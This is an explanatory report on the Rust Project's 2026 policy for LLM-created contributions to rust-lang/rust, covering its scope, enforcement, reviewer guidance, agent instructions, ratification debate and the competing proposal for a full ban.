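Cargo and rustfmt don't appear to have published their own LLM rules. Nelson would still like a project-wide policy for repositories without their own rules, and for chats, forums and public communications. The project-wide ban clarfonthey has proposed would also cover them.

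### What reaches Rust programmers

LLM-created code can therefore reach Rust users without meeting the conditions of the experiment. Beránek and Jung write that programmers get these tools through Rustup, Rust's installer, so a feature that an LLM wrote for rust-analyzer would reach them the same way as a change to the compiler.

LLVM is a bigger gap, because its code affects the programs that people compile. LLVM's policy lets contributors use any tool they like, as long as a human reads and reviews the output. Rust builds on a copy of LLVM, so it takes in whatever LLVM's developers accept. The Rust teams could hardly avoid this without giving up new versions of LLVM, and a rule for the rust-lang organisation wouldn't change what LLVM's developers merge.

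The policy controls how people contribute to one repository, so someone who wants a Rust toolchain without LLM-created code can't rely on it. This doesn't make the tools unsafe, since their maintainers also review changes.

### Teams that did not ratify

The policy's scope also depends on who is responsible for a piece of work. The draft that Cross reviewed applied to every issue, PR description and comment in rust-lang/rust. Cross pointed out on 14 May that most of the language team's collective work is reviewing proposals that people post there. The draft would have banned LLM-written proposals to the team, but the team wasn't taking part in the vote. Cross felt like an outsider, and asked whether Nelson could narrow the scope instead of restarting the procedure. Nelson agreed, and asked what else the language team wanted to exclude.

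The Rust Project's final text names the language team and the edition team as examples of teams that can set their own rules. It lists these exclusions:

- the language team's proposals and tracking issues (the threads in which developers follow the progress of a feature)
- stabilization reports, which make the case that an experimental feature is ready for all users
- language documentation and the style guide
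- the names of compiler lints
- direct quotations from any of these in documentation or diagnostics

Some items on the exemption list were already out of scope, such as the Rust Reference, which is a submodule. The style guide is neither a submodule nor a subtree, so its exemption depends on the list.

Under the policy, an LLM may suggest a lint's name, such as `unused_variables`, because the language team is responsible for names, but a person has to write the lint's message. The compiler often prints a lint's name with its warning, so an LLM-suggested name would break the ban on LLM-written diagnostics if the policy had no exception for quotations.

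Stabilization reports are more awkward, because the report may be in the description of a PR that also changes the compiler. The policy doesn't forbid using an LLM to draft the report, but the code still has to follow the August rules, and presumably so does the rest of the description. A compiler reviewer who has never volunteered to read LLM output could still find several pages of it at the top of a PR.

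The final policy also has no rule on whether a team that has ratified it can withdraw, though it lets the Leadership Council change the amendment procedure if a team can no longer make decisions about its own work. On 11 June, in the discussion of jyn514's proposal, compiler team member tmandry wrote that a team could certainly withdraw without the others' consent, and that the text should make this explicit. clarfonthey doubted that this would work for the compiler and library teams, because changes to either part affect the other so much, but thought rustdoc might manage it by moving to its own repository and becoming a subtree.

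## How can the rules be enforced if LLM use cannot be proved?

A contributor who has an LLM write a function and then ticks the box saying they didn't use one probably won't be caught. The Rust Project admits in the policy that many of its clauses are unenforceable. The policy's stated aim is to "remove plausible deniability", so that people must either follow the rules or break them on purpose.

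Before August, people who submitted LLM-written code without saying so could say they didn't know anyone minded, and moderators had no good answer because the working rules were hard to find. The policy removes that excuse and makes contributors responsible for everything they submit, so they can't blame an agent for posting a banned comment in their name.

Nelson argues that a clear rule lets moderators identify a violation from what somebody did, and consider intent only when deciding how to respond. For example, a newcomer who posts an LLM-written PR description without marking it has broken the rules, even if they didn't understand them.

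Some rules are easy to enforce. Anyone can see whether a disclosed PR has tests, or whether a review bot has its own account. The rules that are hard to enforce depend on what happened on the contributor's computer.

### The comparison with money laundering

To explain its approach, the policy links to McKenzie's essay about banking, *Money laundering and AML compliance*, which calls money laundering "a process crime". Governments made it illegal mainly because hiding the source of money makes other crimes harder to stop, not because of its direct harm.

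The Cato Institute quotes McKenzie on how the rules work in practice. Criminals who handle enough money eventually need a bank account, and they have to lie to get one. The bank keeps an exact record of the lie for years, and the authorities can find it. Prosecutors may be able to prove the lie even if they can't prove the crime behind it.

Rust's PR template includes a question about LLM use, so a contributor who wants to hide an LLM's part has to make a false statement on a public page, under their own account name.

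The comparison is limited because investigators can check a bank customer's story against tax records, employers and other banks, while moderators have no similar sources. To show that someone lied about using an LLM, moderators still have to show that the person used one. The policy therefore makes it harder to plead ignorance, but it doesn't make LLM use easier to prove. Moderators mostly have to hope that contributors give themselves away, perhaps by leaving in a line that a coding tool added.

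Rules like these can still change what most people do. Bits about Money, McKenzie's newsletter, compares them to road regulations that lower speeds on average in order to prevent deaths. By that standard, Rust's policy could succeed even if some people lie, as long as enough others disclose their LLM use or write the code themselves.

### How much cheating to accept

The policy also quotes the saying "the optimal amount of fraud is not zero". McKenzie argues in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* that crime rates are a policy choice. Dan Davies's book *Lying for Money* contains the same idea, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*. Stricter checks prevent more fraud but cost more and inconvenience more honest people, and at some point another check costs more than the fraud it would stop.

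If reviewers spent ten minutes investigating each of the roughly 200 PRs that rust-lang/rust receives in a week, they would need 33 hours, nearly a full-time job. Most of the people they questioned would probably have done nothing wrong.

The teams can't tell from the maxim how much cheating to accept, and they have no estimate of how much there is. A bank eventually notices many of its losses, but the project may never discover that an LLM wrote a PR if the contributor hides it and the PR is good enough to merge.

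### What a reviewer does with a suspicious PR

The first check is the PR template. The Rust Project's version with checkboxes warns authors that a reviewer may ask about LLMs if they tick neither. The version without checkboxes, which was on the project's beta branch in early September, only asks authors to disclose any LLM use. The checkboxes suit the policy's aim better, because an author who ignores the version without them has made no statement and can later say they overlooked the request.

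According to the Rust Project's guide for reviewers, a reviewer may close a PR immediately if the author deletes the question without answering it. Reviewers may also close a PR that is "obviously" LLM-created but has no disclosure, though they don't have to. The guide supplies a message that gives the reason for closing the PR, invites the author to open other PRs that follow the policy, and points to the mentoring channel.

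The guide's examples of obvious signs are:

- a description that is completely wrong or doesn't match the code
- a description that lists the exact tests the author ran, or useless checks such as `git diff --check`
- replies to the reviewer with the same faults

None of these signs proves LLM use. A careful newcomer might list test commands because another project asked for them, and someone who changed the code at the last minute might forget to update the description. Publishing the signs also makes them less useful. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, one participant joked that Nelson had given away the secret of `git diff --check` and that reviewers would need "another signal". Since the guide tells authors not to list routine tests, a PR that lists them mainly suggests that its author hasn't read the guide.

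The guide gives reviewers a better method for borderline PRs, which is to ask the author to reproduce the bug, explain the change in their own words, find the relevant edge cases, or justify the tests. If the author can't, the PR isn't ready to merge, whether or not an LLM wrote the code. An author could still get around this by putting the questions to an LLM and rewording its answers.

If an author denies using an LLM and the reviewer still has doubts, Nelson asks the reviewer to report the case privately to the moderators and not to accuse anyone. A report isn't meant as a penalty, and the moderators also want to see cases that turn out to be innocent. Moderators may notice a pattern across several PRs that no single reviewer would see.

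The guide's ready-made message does not fit this advice well, because a reviewer who posts it is publicly telling the author that the PR appears to be LLM-generated. The policy allows reviewers to act openly when a violation is clear, but they have to judge what counts as clear.

### Penalties

The honesty rule is the only one of the policy's own rules that carries a Code of Conduct penalty. Contributors who deliberately misrepresent whether or how much they used an LLM first get a warning, and may be banned if they do it again.

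Reviewers and moderators have discretion over everything else. For minor violations, the Rust Project recommends telling the author exactly what they must fix before anyone can review the PR. For major violations, it recommends closing the PR or issue. In the discussion of jyn514's proposal on 16 May, clarfonthey expected that people who made an honest mistake would almost always get an explanation and a chance to fix it.

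A contributor who is asked whether an LLM wrote their doc-comment is safer telling the truth. If they admit that it did, the reviewer will probably just ask for a new one. If they deny it and the truth comes out, the moderators can issue a warning.

Contributors have some incentive to hide LLM use until someone asks about it. Those who disclose LLM-written code have to find a willing reviewer and meet a higher testing standard, while those who hide it can join the normal queue and risk only a warning the first time. The policy therefore relies on people not wanting to lie to reviewers they hope to work with again. That seems reasonable for newcomers who want to join the project, but it is less likely to work for someone who wants a single merged PR to mention in a job application.

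### Why style is not evidence

The policy tells reviewers that "style is not evidence". It says that people who speak English as a second language, neurodivergent people, and people who over-explain are especially likely to face false accusations.

Early research on automatic detectors supports the warning about second-language speakers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors at the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. OpenAI withdrew its own detector the same year because it wasn't accurate enough. The study's results are now dated because detectors and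 LLMs have changed a great deal, and it tested essays rather than PRs.

Even a good detector could accuse mostly innocent authors if few people were cheating. A detector might catch 90% of concealed LLM-written PRs and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If 4 of the week's 200 PRs are LLM-written and concealed, it flags three or four of those and about ten others, so nearly three-quarters of the accused authors are innocent. If there are 100 such PRs, only about one accused author in twenty is innocent. Reviewers don't know how many there are, so they can't tell how likely a flagged author is to be innocent.

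The same applies to reviewers who rely on their own judgement. Sean McArthur thinks LLM output is easy enough to recognise, but people who believe this are judging only from the cases they spotted, because they don't find out about the ones they missed.

The warning about style is compatible with the policy's definition of LLM-created text, though the two seem to conflict because the definition assumes that an LLM's draft sets a style that editing can hardly change. Many readers may dislike how LLMs write, and that can justify a rule even if a particular person's style is poor evidence that they broke it.

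### Instructions for coding agents

The Rust Project's agent instructions, in AGENTS.md, distinguish between work that is missing a requirement and work that the rules prohibit. If only the reviewer's name is missing, the agent can wait for it. If the user wants a doc-comment, the agent must stop, even if there is a reviewer, the work is tested or the user promises to edit the text later. It may explain what the comment should tell readers, but it may not suggest wording to paste in, even as a "draft" or "template".

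The agent must explain why it is stopping and tell the user where to go next. If the user reports a bug in Cargo, for example, the agent sends them to Cargo's own repository without investigating. It can still explain code or review the user's work if the user asks for that separately.

By 30 August the file linked to a section on disclosure requirements that wasn't in the policy text of 5 August, so the teams may have amended the policy.

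AGENTS.md probably works best on people who would break the rules by accident. An agent that follows the file refuses prohibited work before a reviewer has to see it. It also reminds the user to disclose LLM use before uploading anything, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know the rules. But if an agent is working unsupervised, there may be nobody to read the reminder.

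The file can't stop someone who wants to cheat. A contributor can delete it, or copy code into a chat window where the LLM never sees the file. The agent also can't check what the user tells it, and under the file's rules "John Doe is reviewing this" is enough.

Sjors (2025), in *doc*, described similar limits when proposing an AGENTS.md file for Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software. The file suggested that agents name themselves in the commit message. In Sjors's experience they usually did, but anyone who wanted to hide the LLM could edit the message. This is one developer's impression from more than a year ago, and the instruction was much simpler than Rust's long list of conditions.

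### Should draft PRs need a disclosure?

Contributors can open experimental PRs with undisclosed LLM code, for example to start a crater run. On 17 May, in the discussion of jyn514's proposal, library team member Josh Triplett filed a concern demanding disclosure in these PRs too. Triplett accepted the exception for experimental PRs as a compromise. But developers sometimes build on other people's drafts or revive abandoned ones, and without disclosure they could unknowingly be working from LLM output.

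Cross objected that the ratifying teams didn't own the whole repository. They could set rules for the code they reviewed, but a PR that asked for no review and would never merge was a matter for the whole project. Code from anywhere else carried the same risk, so Cross wanted the policy to explain what people should check before building on it.

Many drafts also have no description, which posed a practical problem. An author might even have opened the PR as a draft to read the policy and work out a proper disclosure. Cross suggested requiring early disclosure only from authors who planned to ask for a review later. Another participant suggested recommending disclosure without requiring it.

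Triplett replied that the author's plans were irrelevant because somebody else might pick up the code. That person would have to ask whether an LLM had written it, and the policy was partly meant to make such questions unnecessary.

Nelson thought it reasonable to ask a draft's original author whether an LLM had written the code, since developers already check the licence before they copy code from another project. Nelson also thought that asking about one draft would create less distrust than investigating every new PR. If the author didn't answer, Nelson would assume that an LLM had written the code and apply the experiment's conditions. Jack Huey (jackh726), a member of the types team, also strongly disagreed with Triplett. Huey wrote that disclosure had disadvantages as well as advantages, and that requiring it for work that nobody was meant to review went against the spirit of the rule.

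The concern was still open on 10 June, when jyn514 reported that the participants thought they had found a way forward. The final text recommends disclosure, rather than requiring it, while a PR is still an experiment.

This is a sensible result for throwaway tests, which few people will reuse. But the final policy leaves out Nelson's answer for authors who don't reply, so someone who revives an old draft has no written rule to follow. Treating the code as LLM-created would be safest. The honesty rule still applies to experiments. An author may leave both boxes in the template blank, but an author who used an LLM may not tick the box to deny it.

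### What disclosure costs contributors

Disclosure can affect how people treat a contributor. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, the contributor with more than 100 PRs complained that the community now felt justified in sending their work to the "slop" queue. Someone had moved their request for a reviewer to `#llm-mentoring`, although they didn't need mentoring. Another participant sympathised but asked the contributor to stop using LLMs to create code while the project worked out its rules.

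The separate queue is deliberate, but the channel's name is easier to criticise. The name suits newcomers, but an experienced contributor who only needs a willing reviewer could reasonably find it insulting and might disclose less next time.

Harassment is a more serious risk. The policy forbids harassing contributors for using an LLM, and Nelson adds that this applies even when the policy bans that use. A reviewer can still close the PR or decline to read LLM-written code, but can't insult the author. The project's Code of Conduct already covers harassment, so moderators don't need a new penalty for it.

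The moderators have much less power over what happens elsewhere. On 16 May clarfonthey wrote in the discussion of jyn514's proposal that people had shared quotations from it without context, and that this had led to "some truly horrendous stuff" the day before. clarfonthey gave no details, so it isn't clear who the targets were or whether any of them had used an LLM. But the incident makes Nelson's fear of harassment by outsiders more credible. A contributor who shares that fear has a reason to hide their LLM use, and a warning from the moderators may not outweigh it.

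## How did the teams reach the decision?

The decision took six months. The Rust project began by collecting opinions, failed to agree on a project-wide rule, and settled for a policy for one repository. Members' objections changed a proposed near-total ban on LLM-written code into an experiment.

### From opinions to a proposal

Niko Matsakis (nikomatsakis on GitHub) writes in *Diverse perspectives on AI from Rust contributors and maintainers* that the project began gathering members' views on AI in a shared document on 6 February 2026. He summarised the document around 27 February. He wanted to cover the full range of arguments, so he mostly let people's quotations stand, and he warned readers to be careful about how they characterised the result. The summary doesn't show how many members held each view, a gap Matsakis complained about all spring.

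By mid-April members had also written more than 3,000 messages about LLM policy on Zulip, but talks on a project-wide rule had stalled. Nelson had proposed one version of the rule, which gave teams outside rust-lang/rust a lot of leeway.

On 17 April Nelson opened the narrower proposal, meant only for the teams that do most of their work in rust-lang/rust. The early reactions were good. Jieyou Xu, whom a bot had picked at random as the reviewer, liked the draft because it was short and used concrete examples. David Wood (davidtwco) of the compiler team was happy with it as an initial policy. The draft grew longer, though, and the PR had 33 commits by 14 May and 69 by 12 June.

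### Arguing without numbers

Rust Project members spent much of April arguing about whether they knew enough to make a policy. Matsakis felt a few outspoken people, possibly including himself, were setting the direction. He could accept a restrictive policy if it was explicitly temporary, and he suggested that the Leadership Council appoint three to five people to write a permanent one. Nelson's text would apply while that group made progress and lapse if it disbanded without a result.

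Matsakis also wanted polls because he didn't know, for example, how many compiler team members would accept a separate review queue for LLM-written code, or how many recent contributors used LLMs every day. He worried most about future contributors, many of whom will write code with LLMs. Rust had originally chosen GitHub over the bug tracker Bugzilla because that was where the people were, and he thought a strict policy would push these contributors away.

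On 19 April Nelson replied with a count of the people who had been in touch privately since the draft appeared. Only three project members among them were unhappy with the draft, and all three had already said publicly that they wanted looser rules. Nelson admitted that the sample wasn't representative, but saw no sign of a "silent majority" against the policy. Jack Huey answered that he wasn't in the count and could probably name at least three others who wanted looser rules. Matsakis called the figures worse than no data because they could give a false impression.

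Supporters of stricter rules had no better evidence. clarfonthey claimed that most of the project wanted a total ban, but didn't give a count either. Nelson's stronger argument was that the teams didn't need a survey, because an FCP would bring out any serious objection. That is true of people on the voting teams, but it doesn't help with people who had no vote, such as Matsakis.

Nelson also asked Matsakis whether the draft was worse than having no policy. Matsakis decided that it was. He expected the draft to set a precedent, after which people who favoured restrictions would have no reason to compromise.

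### What the objections changed

The April draft banned all LLM-written code except trivial changes. Huey wrote that, as a compiler team member, he wasn't sure he could let this pass without filing a concern. He proposed allowing such code if a reviewer had agreed to it beforehand, the author and reviewer both reviewed it thoroughly, and it wasn't critical. Another commenter, alice-i-cecile, suggested also requiring good tests, which are less work to write with an LLM. Wood also wanted to let teams or individual maintainers experiment.

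Nelson doubted that the members could agree on this, but drafted an experiment clause on a separate branch to avoid acting as a gatekeeper. By mid-May the clause was in the main text.

Huey still objected to a May version of the clause, which required contributors to notify an entire team before anyone could merge LLM-generated code. On 13 May he said this showed a lack of trust in reviewers, who shouldn't merge code they aren't confident about anyway. He also insisted that whoever agreed to an LLM-written PR should have to review it. The final policy includes that rule but not the team-wide notice.

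The penalties changed in the same way. An early draft treated posting LLM-written comments from a personal account as a Code of Conduct matter, as it did lying about LLM use. Project member Darksonn thought it needlessly hostile to threaten newcomers with a moderation warning for pasting in an LLM's reply, when a reviewer could tell them to stop. Nelson removed the provision, leaving only the penalty for lying about LLM use.

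Wood offered an explanation of why people with very different views could approve the same text. Some members believed that LLM use was unethical and nobody should do it. Others thought people should be free to use any tool unless it harmed the project's work. The draft included little of the reasoning behind it, so either group could read it as a compromise from its own position.

Wood expected this to cause trouble later. Somebody might propose relaxing a rule because it no longer served a practical purpose, and a reviewer might see the proposal as a demand for yet another concession. So Wood wanted the policy to state a practical basis. Nelson liked the idea and added a section on motivation, adapted from a passage by Matsakis. The section states that the project has no consensus on AI and lists the values its members share.

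### Who had the right to decide?

By 13 May the teams were voting, and Matsakis objected to the procedure. He wrote that rust-lang/rust was so central that its policy would effectively commit the whole project, so the Leadership Council should decide. He had recently accepted the same argument against a plan of his own. He had wanted the language team's involvement in Symposium, an AI-related initiative, to be an official project goal, but withdrew the plan after Jakub Beránek (Kobzol) and others argued that it would commit the project to a position on AI.

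Beránek didn't think the cases were alike. In his view, Symposium presented a one-sided case for AI in programming, while Nelson's draft avoided taking sides. The timing also annoyed him, because he had asked Matsakis about this point a month before. He had seen several earlier policies stall in the same way. Somebody proposed rules to deal with a problem in rust-lang/rust, then somebody else wanted to extend them to the whole project, where agreement was much harder to reach.

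Matsakis withdrew his objection the same day. He now agreed that the teams that review code in the repository had the right to set its rules, but he still thought this was a bad way to decide. He denied stalling, saying it wasn't obvious to him that 40 people would tick their boxes faster than the Council could act. He worried that people would see the policy as Rust's position and that reporters might call the Rust Foundation about it. He also took some of the blame for the lack of data. He had planned a survey and met experts to learn how to avoid leading questions, but he never finished it.

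Press coverage only partly supports his prediction. Linuxiac's August headline referred to Rust adopting an official policy and did not mention the repository. But Linuxiac's *Rust May Limit AI-Generated Work in Its Core Repository*, published while the policy was a draft, described its scope correctly and listed the teams that could set their own rules.

Manish Goregaokar (Manishearth), a member of the rustdoc team, argued that the Council lacked the authority in any case. Under its charter, the Council can establish the project's official position, for example when outsiders need to know it. Goregaokar didn't think the policy fell under this power, and noted that the charter makes top-level teams the final decision-makers in their own areas.

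Of the five ratifying teams, the compiler and library teams are top-level teams. Goregaokar's argument still holds for the other three, because the Rust Project's charter lets subteams make their own decisions within their purviews. It is weaker for a repository that several teams share. Cross thought the Council could later decide that the drawbacks of a separate policy for rust-lang/rust outweighed the benefits.

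Goregaokar thought the project had overcorrected from the old Core Team, which had handled any question that seemed to concern the whole project. The Council leaves such questions alone unless its charter lists them or everyone is comfortable delegating them. The LLM debate reminded Goregaokar of the exhausting arguments over Rust's 2018 edition, in which a few passionate people dominated the discussion and often talked past each other. Goregaokar wanted a small group that everyone trusted to collect opinions and then decide, but didn't think the project had that trust yet.

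### Does the policy read as anti-AI?

In the same exchange, Beránek wrote that nobody could in good faith read the draft as pro-AI or anti-AI. Darksonn disagreed because the draft, though it allowed other uses of LLMs, banned using them to write code, which Darksonn considered their most important use in programming.

Beránek answered that he found writing code one of the less interesting uses of LLMs, and that the draft no longer banned it completely. He also thought the project couldn't control how people interpreted the policy. If he tweeted that he vibe-coded 95% of his software, some people would conclude that Rust was fully embracing AI.

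Darksonn's reading is reasonable for programmers who mainly use LLMs to write code, since they can't submit that code unless somebody volunteers to review it. But many outsiders had the opposite complaint. One commenter would rather have seen Rust disappear than accept LLM-written code that didn't work. Be-ing, who wanted a complete ban, said the draft had restored their confidence in Rust after a week of watching other projects embrace LLMs. Nelson had expected pressure from opponents of LLMs, and wrote in April that the community's reaction to hearing that Rust's developers use them had been a major concern during drafting.

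### A locked thread and 32 boxes

Outsiders began arriving during the vote. On 15 May the developer Drew DeVault's website reproduced the list of topics that jyn514 had barred from the discussion, including the environmental impact of LLMs. On 17 May the moderators locked the thread as "too heated". The moderator apiraino told one commenter that the project couldn't make everyone happy and hoped instead for an acceptable compromise that left everybody slightly unhappy.

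GitHub also blocked review comments while the thread was locked, so Cross had to reopen it briefly to post one. The thread was locked again on 23 May, and Nelson reopened it the next day, when the RustWeek conference was over and people had time again.

By then, hardly anyone could tell how the vote stood. clarfonthey worked it out by hand on 24 May, using the rule that all but two members of each team must approve. The result appears in the discussion of jyn514's proposal:

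| Team | Members | Approvals needed | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Rustdoc | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Compiler | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Libs | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The bootstrap team had no separate list. These lists contain 32 boxes for 30 people, because oli-obk and spastorino are each on both the types and compiler teams. However, participants often spoke of 40 names.

The teams had 25 approvals between them, one more than the total they needed, but the proposal couldn't pass because libs was one short. Counting by team prevents a large team from outvoting a small one. It also makes the threshold uneven, since a team of five needs 60% of its members and a team of 13 needs about 85%. If the teams had pooled their boxes and applied the rule once, they would have needed 30 approvals.

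Even if every box had been ticked, that wouldn't have been enough, because one concern was still open. Josh Triplett of the library team had filed it because he wanted the policy to require disclosure for experimental PRs.

### The last concerns and the merge

Triplett promised not to let the block "sit there" and set aside time to work on it with Nelson, Huey and Amanieu, another member of the library team. They also had to deal with a second concern, which Triplett didn't specify. Nobody had formally filed it yet because of the lock.

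The Council did not get involved. Somebody had nominated the PR for discussion at a Council meeting, but Cross removed the nomination label on 5 June. On 10 June Nelson was still too busy to write up the solution the group had in mind. The final text gave Triplett a recommendation instead of a requirement.

The teams merged the PR between 12 June, when it was still open, and the announcement on 5 August. In the announcement, Nelson argued that written rules were better than unwritten ones and that a policy "everyone kinda dislikes" would push the project to improve how it makes decisions. Nelson didn't claim that every rule was good. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, Nelson wrote of being "still kind of amazed this actually happened".

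### How the rules can change

Nelson wanted the policy to be easier to change than it had been to adopt. Under a draft from May, a major change needed a simple majority of the members of the teams using the repository, "without concerns". Cross pointed out that this could mean either that a single concern would block the change, in which case the majority hardly mattered, or that the majority could override concerns, which would break with Rust's usual practice.

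In the thread on jyn514's proposal on 17 May, Triplett preferred a full FCP. Rust's teams don't normally decide by voting, and Triplett didn't want them to start, even though a majority rule would probably have made it easier to tighten the policy. Cross expected the policy to be extremely hard to relax if any one of dozens of people could block a change. alice-i-cecile also doubted that consensus was the best method for such a sensitive subject, because failing to decide has consequences too.

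Nelson chose the lighter MCP procedure but still let concerns block a change. Under the final text, a major change needs two approvals from each of the five teams and no concerns. Typo fixes need only an ordinary approval, and the advice in the compiler developers' handbook can change without a special procedure.

The low number of approvals therefore doesn't help much if somebody objects. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the 30 people on the May lists has a 5% chance of blocking a given change, independently of the others. The chance that nobody blocks it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If each person's chance is 2%, it is about 55%. In practice people influence each other, and authors can often resolve a concern by changing the text, as Nelson did several times. But more controversial changes are still less likely to get through.

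Tyler Mandry (tmandry) of the compiler team raised this problem on 11 June. Mandry was very uncomfortable with a policy that the compiler team couldn't change if a member of any other ratifying team objected. Concerns are hard enough to overcome within one large team, and Mandry thought such a rule would favour doing nothing. Mandry wanted each team to use its own lightweight procedure, with a fallback for teams that had none. clarfonthey preferred the library team's plan for some of its own decisions, which would let a full FCP override a concern.

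The final text keeps the veto but lets the Leadership Council change the amendment procedure through an FCP if the procedure proves unworkable, especially if it prevents a team from making decisions about its own work. This partly answers Mandry, although the Council can also act only if none of its representatives objects.

The policy can end in three ways:

- The ratifying teams can dissolve it by an FCP, which a single concern can block.
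- The Council can dissolve it by an FCP if somebody shows evidence that it is actively harming the Rust project.
- A dedicated project-wide body, such as an LLM committee, can set a policy of its own, which then takes precedence.

The last of these came out of another disagreement. On 14 May Cross wanted the Council to be able to replace the policy with a project-wide one without proving harm. clarfonthey saw a conflict of interest, because Cross would be one of the people deciding. The final text gives this power to the dedicated body, which doesn't have to prove harm either.

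Cross also suggested a moratorium on changes, perhaps for a year, so that people could gain experience with the rules before rewriting them. Nelson was willing, provided the technical advice stayed easy to edit. The final policy makes the advice easy to edit but has no moratorium.

### What has happened since August?

The project doesn't appear to have announced any amendments by early December 2026. The only hint of one is the link in AGENTS.md to a missing section on disclosure, which could be a mistake.

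The survey doesn't seem to have produced any results yet either. A participant in *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* said the survey would ask maintainers and recent contributors for more than a yes or no to LLMs in general. If it does, it could supply the numbers Matsakis asked for in April. But its respondents will already have worked under the policy, and it may miss people who stopped contributing because of the policy.

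The project has made more progress on a smaller decision-making group. By mid-July oli-obk, who had started the FCP, had proposed an LLM committee of four or five people, according to the Rust Project's *Program management update* (2026). The Council would give the committee the power to write and edit a policy for the whole project. Its members would represent different views on LLMs, so everyone in the project would feel comfortable approaching at least one of them. They would also have to make progress despite disagreeing, and keep up with changes in AI without constantly rewriting the rules.

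This is close to the group Matsakis had suggested in April and to the kind of body Goregaokar had wished for. It would also spare the project from having to get approvals from 30 people again, which Nelson called a "nightmare".

Huss (2026) writes in *Leadership Council update* that the Council does most of its work in public GitHub issues and makes decisions by FCP. The update, from early July, lists no achievements related to LLMs. In August the Council was still considering the committee, but by late November its page listed an LLM policy team. The team doesn't appear to have published any rules yet. Once it does, they will override the August policy without a vote by the five teams, and a concern from a member of one of those teams will no longer be enough to stop a change.

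## Should the project have banned LLMs altogether?

In the April proposal, jyn514 gave two reasons for not banning LLMs: the teams probably couldn't agree on a ban, and trying for one would drive many people out of the project. Both reasons concern whether a ban could pass, not whether it would be wrong. In RFC 3959, the project-wide proposal of 4 May 2026, clarfonthey argues that a ban would be right (Rust Project, 2026). The RFC as submitted is 731 lines long, and most of it is argument rather than rules.

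### What RFC 3959 would prohibit

The RFC would apply to every repository in the rust-lang organisation, and to chat messages, blog posts and other RFCs. Reviewers would reject any contribution in which an LLM had made creative decisions, even if the author disclosed this and understood every line. The RFC would not include an experiment or exempt members. Bots couldn't post LLM reviews without supervision, whereas the August policy lets a maintainer approve them. The RFC would also ban configuration files for particular models from the repositories, so the project would probably have to delete AGENTS.md from rust-lang/rust.

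The RFC would still allow some uses. Contributors could use LLMs for trivial changes without disclosing it, which is more lenient than the August policy. They could also post LLM output in comments if they had reviewed it, because readers can hide a comment that doesn't help. The RFC discourages machine translation but doesn't forbid it. If a contributor discloses non-trivial use, the reviewer only rejects the contribution. Moderators step in when somebody repeatedly lies.

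### From disclosure to rejection

The first version was much milder. In *Project-wide LLM policy*, clarfonthey (2026) called it "honesty over purity", meaning that contributors would disclose non-trivial LLM use and maintainers would decide how much of it to accept.

| | RFC 3959 on 4 May | RFC 3959 after 14 May | August policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whole organisation, but teams may set their own rules | Whole organisation | rust-lang/rust |
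| Trivial LLM use | Allowed without disclosure | Allowed without disclosure | Allowed with disclosure |
| Other LLM-created code | Allowed with disclosure if the team accepts it | Rejected | Allowed under the experiment's five conditions |

Some commenters wanted a full ban. lumi-me-not compared disclosing LLM use to stealing somebody's bag of chips and then admitting it. clarfonthey agreed about the ethics but was aiming for a low bar that the project might accept, and worried that some people would lie under a full ban. lumi-me-not replied that the project also can't detect code that somebody wrote on an employer's time without permission, and still doesn't accept it.

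On 14 May clarfonthey changed the RFC to reject all non-trivial LLM use. The main reason was news that Anthropic had begun to run Claude Code, its coding agent, on Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. The RFC had cited Colossus as an extreme case, but clarfonthey wrote that it now powered the tool that "basically everyone on GitHub is using". clarfonthey gave no figures for that, but thought the RFC's other arguments supported a ban anyway.

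The change made the problem of lying worse. Contributors who disclosed LLM use could still get their code merged under the first version, but under the second, disclosing it means certain rejection, while hiding it might work. The RFC responds that the project shouldn't give in to people who say they would lie. This principle is fair, but it doesn't help reviewers who can't tell what an LLM wrote.

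The Leadership Council took the RFC off its discussion list on 11 June because the Council had nothing concrete to decide. Somebody could nominate it again once the teams had dealt with the rust-lang/rust policy. The RFC was still open the next day, and the project doesn't appear to have accepted or rejected it since.

### Are the harms real?

The RFC first objects that companies train LLMs on data they took without permission. Publicly available code still has a licence, and an LLM can help people get around it. The Rust Project's copy of the RFC cites chardet, a Python library whose maintainer rewrote it with Claude Code, although its original licence restricts reuse of the code. It also quotes meeting notes from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by authors. According to the notes, Mark Zuckerberg "wants to move this stuff forward" after employees had looked into licensing.

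A judge ruled for Meta in that case in June 2025, but largely because the authors had made the wrong arguments. The same year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. So the charge is well founded for at least two large companies. The commenter Diggsey objected that the RFC had no business deciding whether to call it theft, and clarfonthey answered that taking a pen from somebody's desk is also stealing, though nobody should be arrested for it.

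The second charge concerns the people who filter training data. The RFC reports monthly pay as low as 27,469 Kenyan shillings at the outsourcing firm Sama. That is roughly $1.30 an hour, at about 130 shillings to the dollar and 160 hours a month. This fits *Time* magazine's January 2023 report that Kenyan workers for OpenAI earned less than $2 an hour. The RFC also suggests that all major AI companies use such firms, but it names only Microsoft as a customer.

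The RFC's argument about pollution relies mostly on Colossus, a data centre in Memphis. It says that 35 gas turbines, installed without a permit, raised nitrogen dioxide around the site by at least 79%. *Time* reported that figure in 2025 as a rise in peak levels near the data centre, not in average levels across the city. The RFC also omits that the county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

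The evidence on energy is much weaker, and the RFC says that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much power most models use. It has better figures for computer prices. The price of a 64 GB set of memory rose from about $200 in November 2024 to nearly $950 in May 2026, which the RFC attributes to demand from AI companies. Higher prices affect Rust directly because contributors need a fairly powerful machine to build the compiler.

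The RFC's section on bias is its least reliable. One of its examples is a 2020 image model, not an LLM, that turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. The RFC also wrongly says that a court found the software company Workday liable for biased hiring tools in 2025. The court only allowed an age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of a larger group. A better example is GitHub Copilot, which in 2024 would not work on code with a variable named `trans`. The RFC acknowledges that LLM-written Rust code won't necessarily contain such biases.

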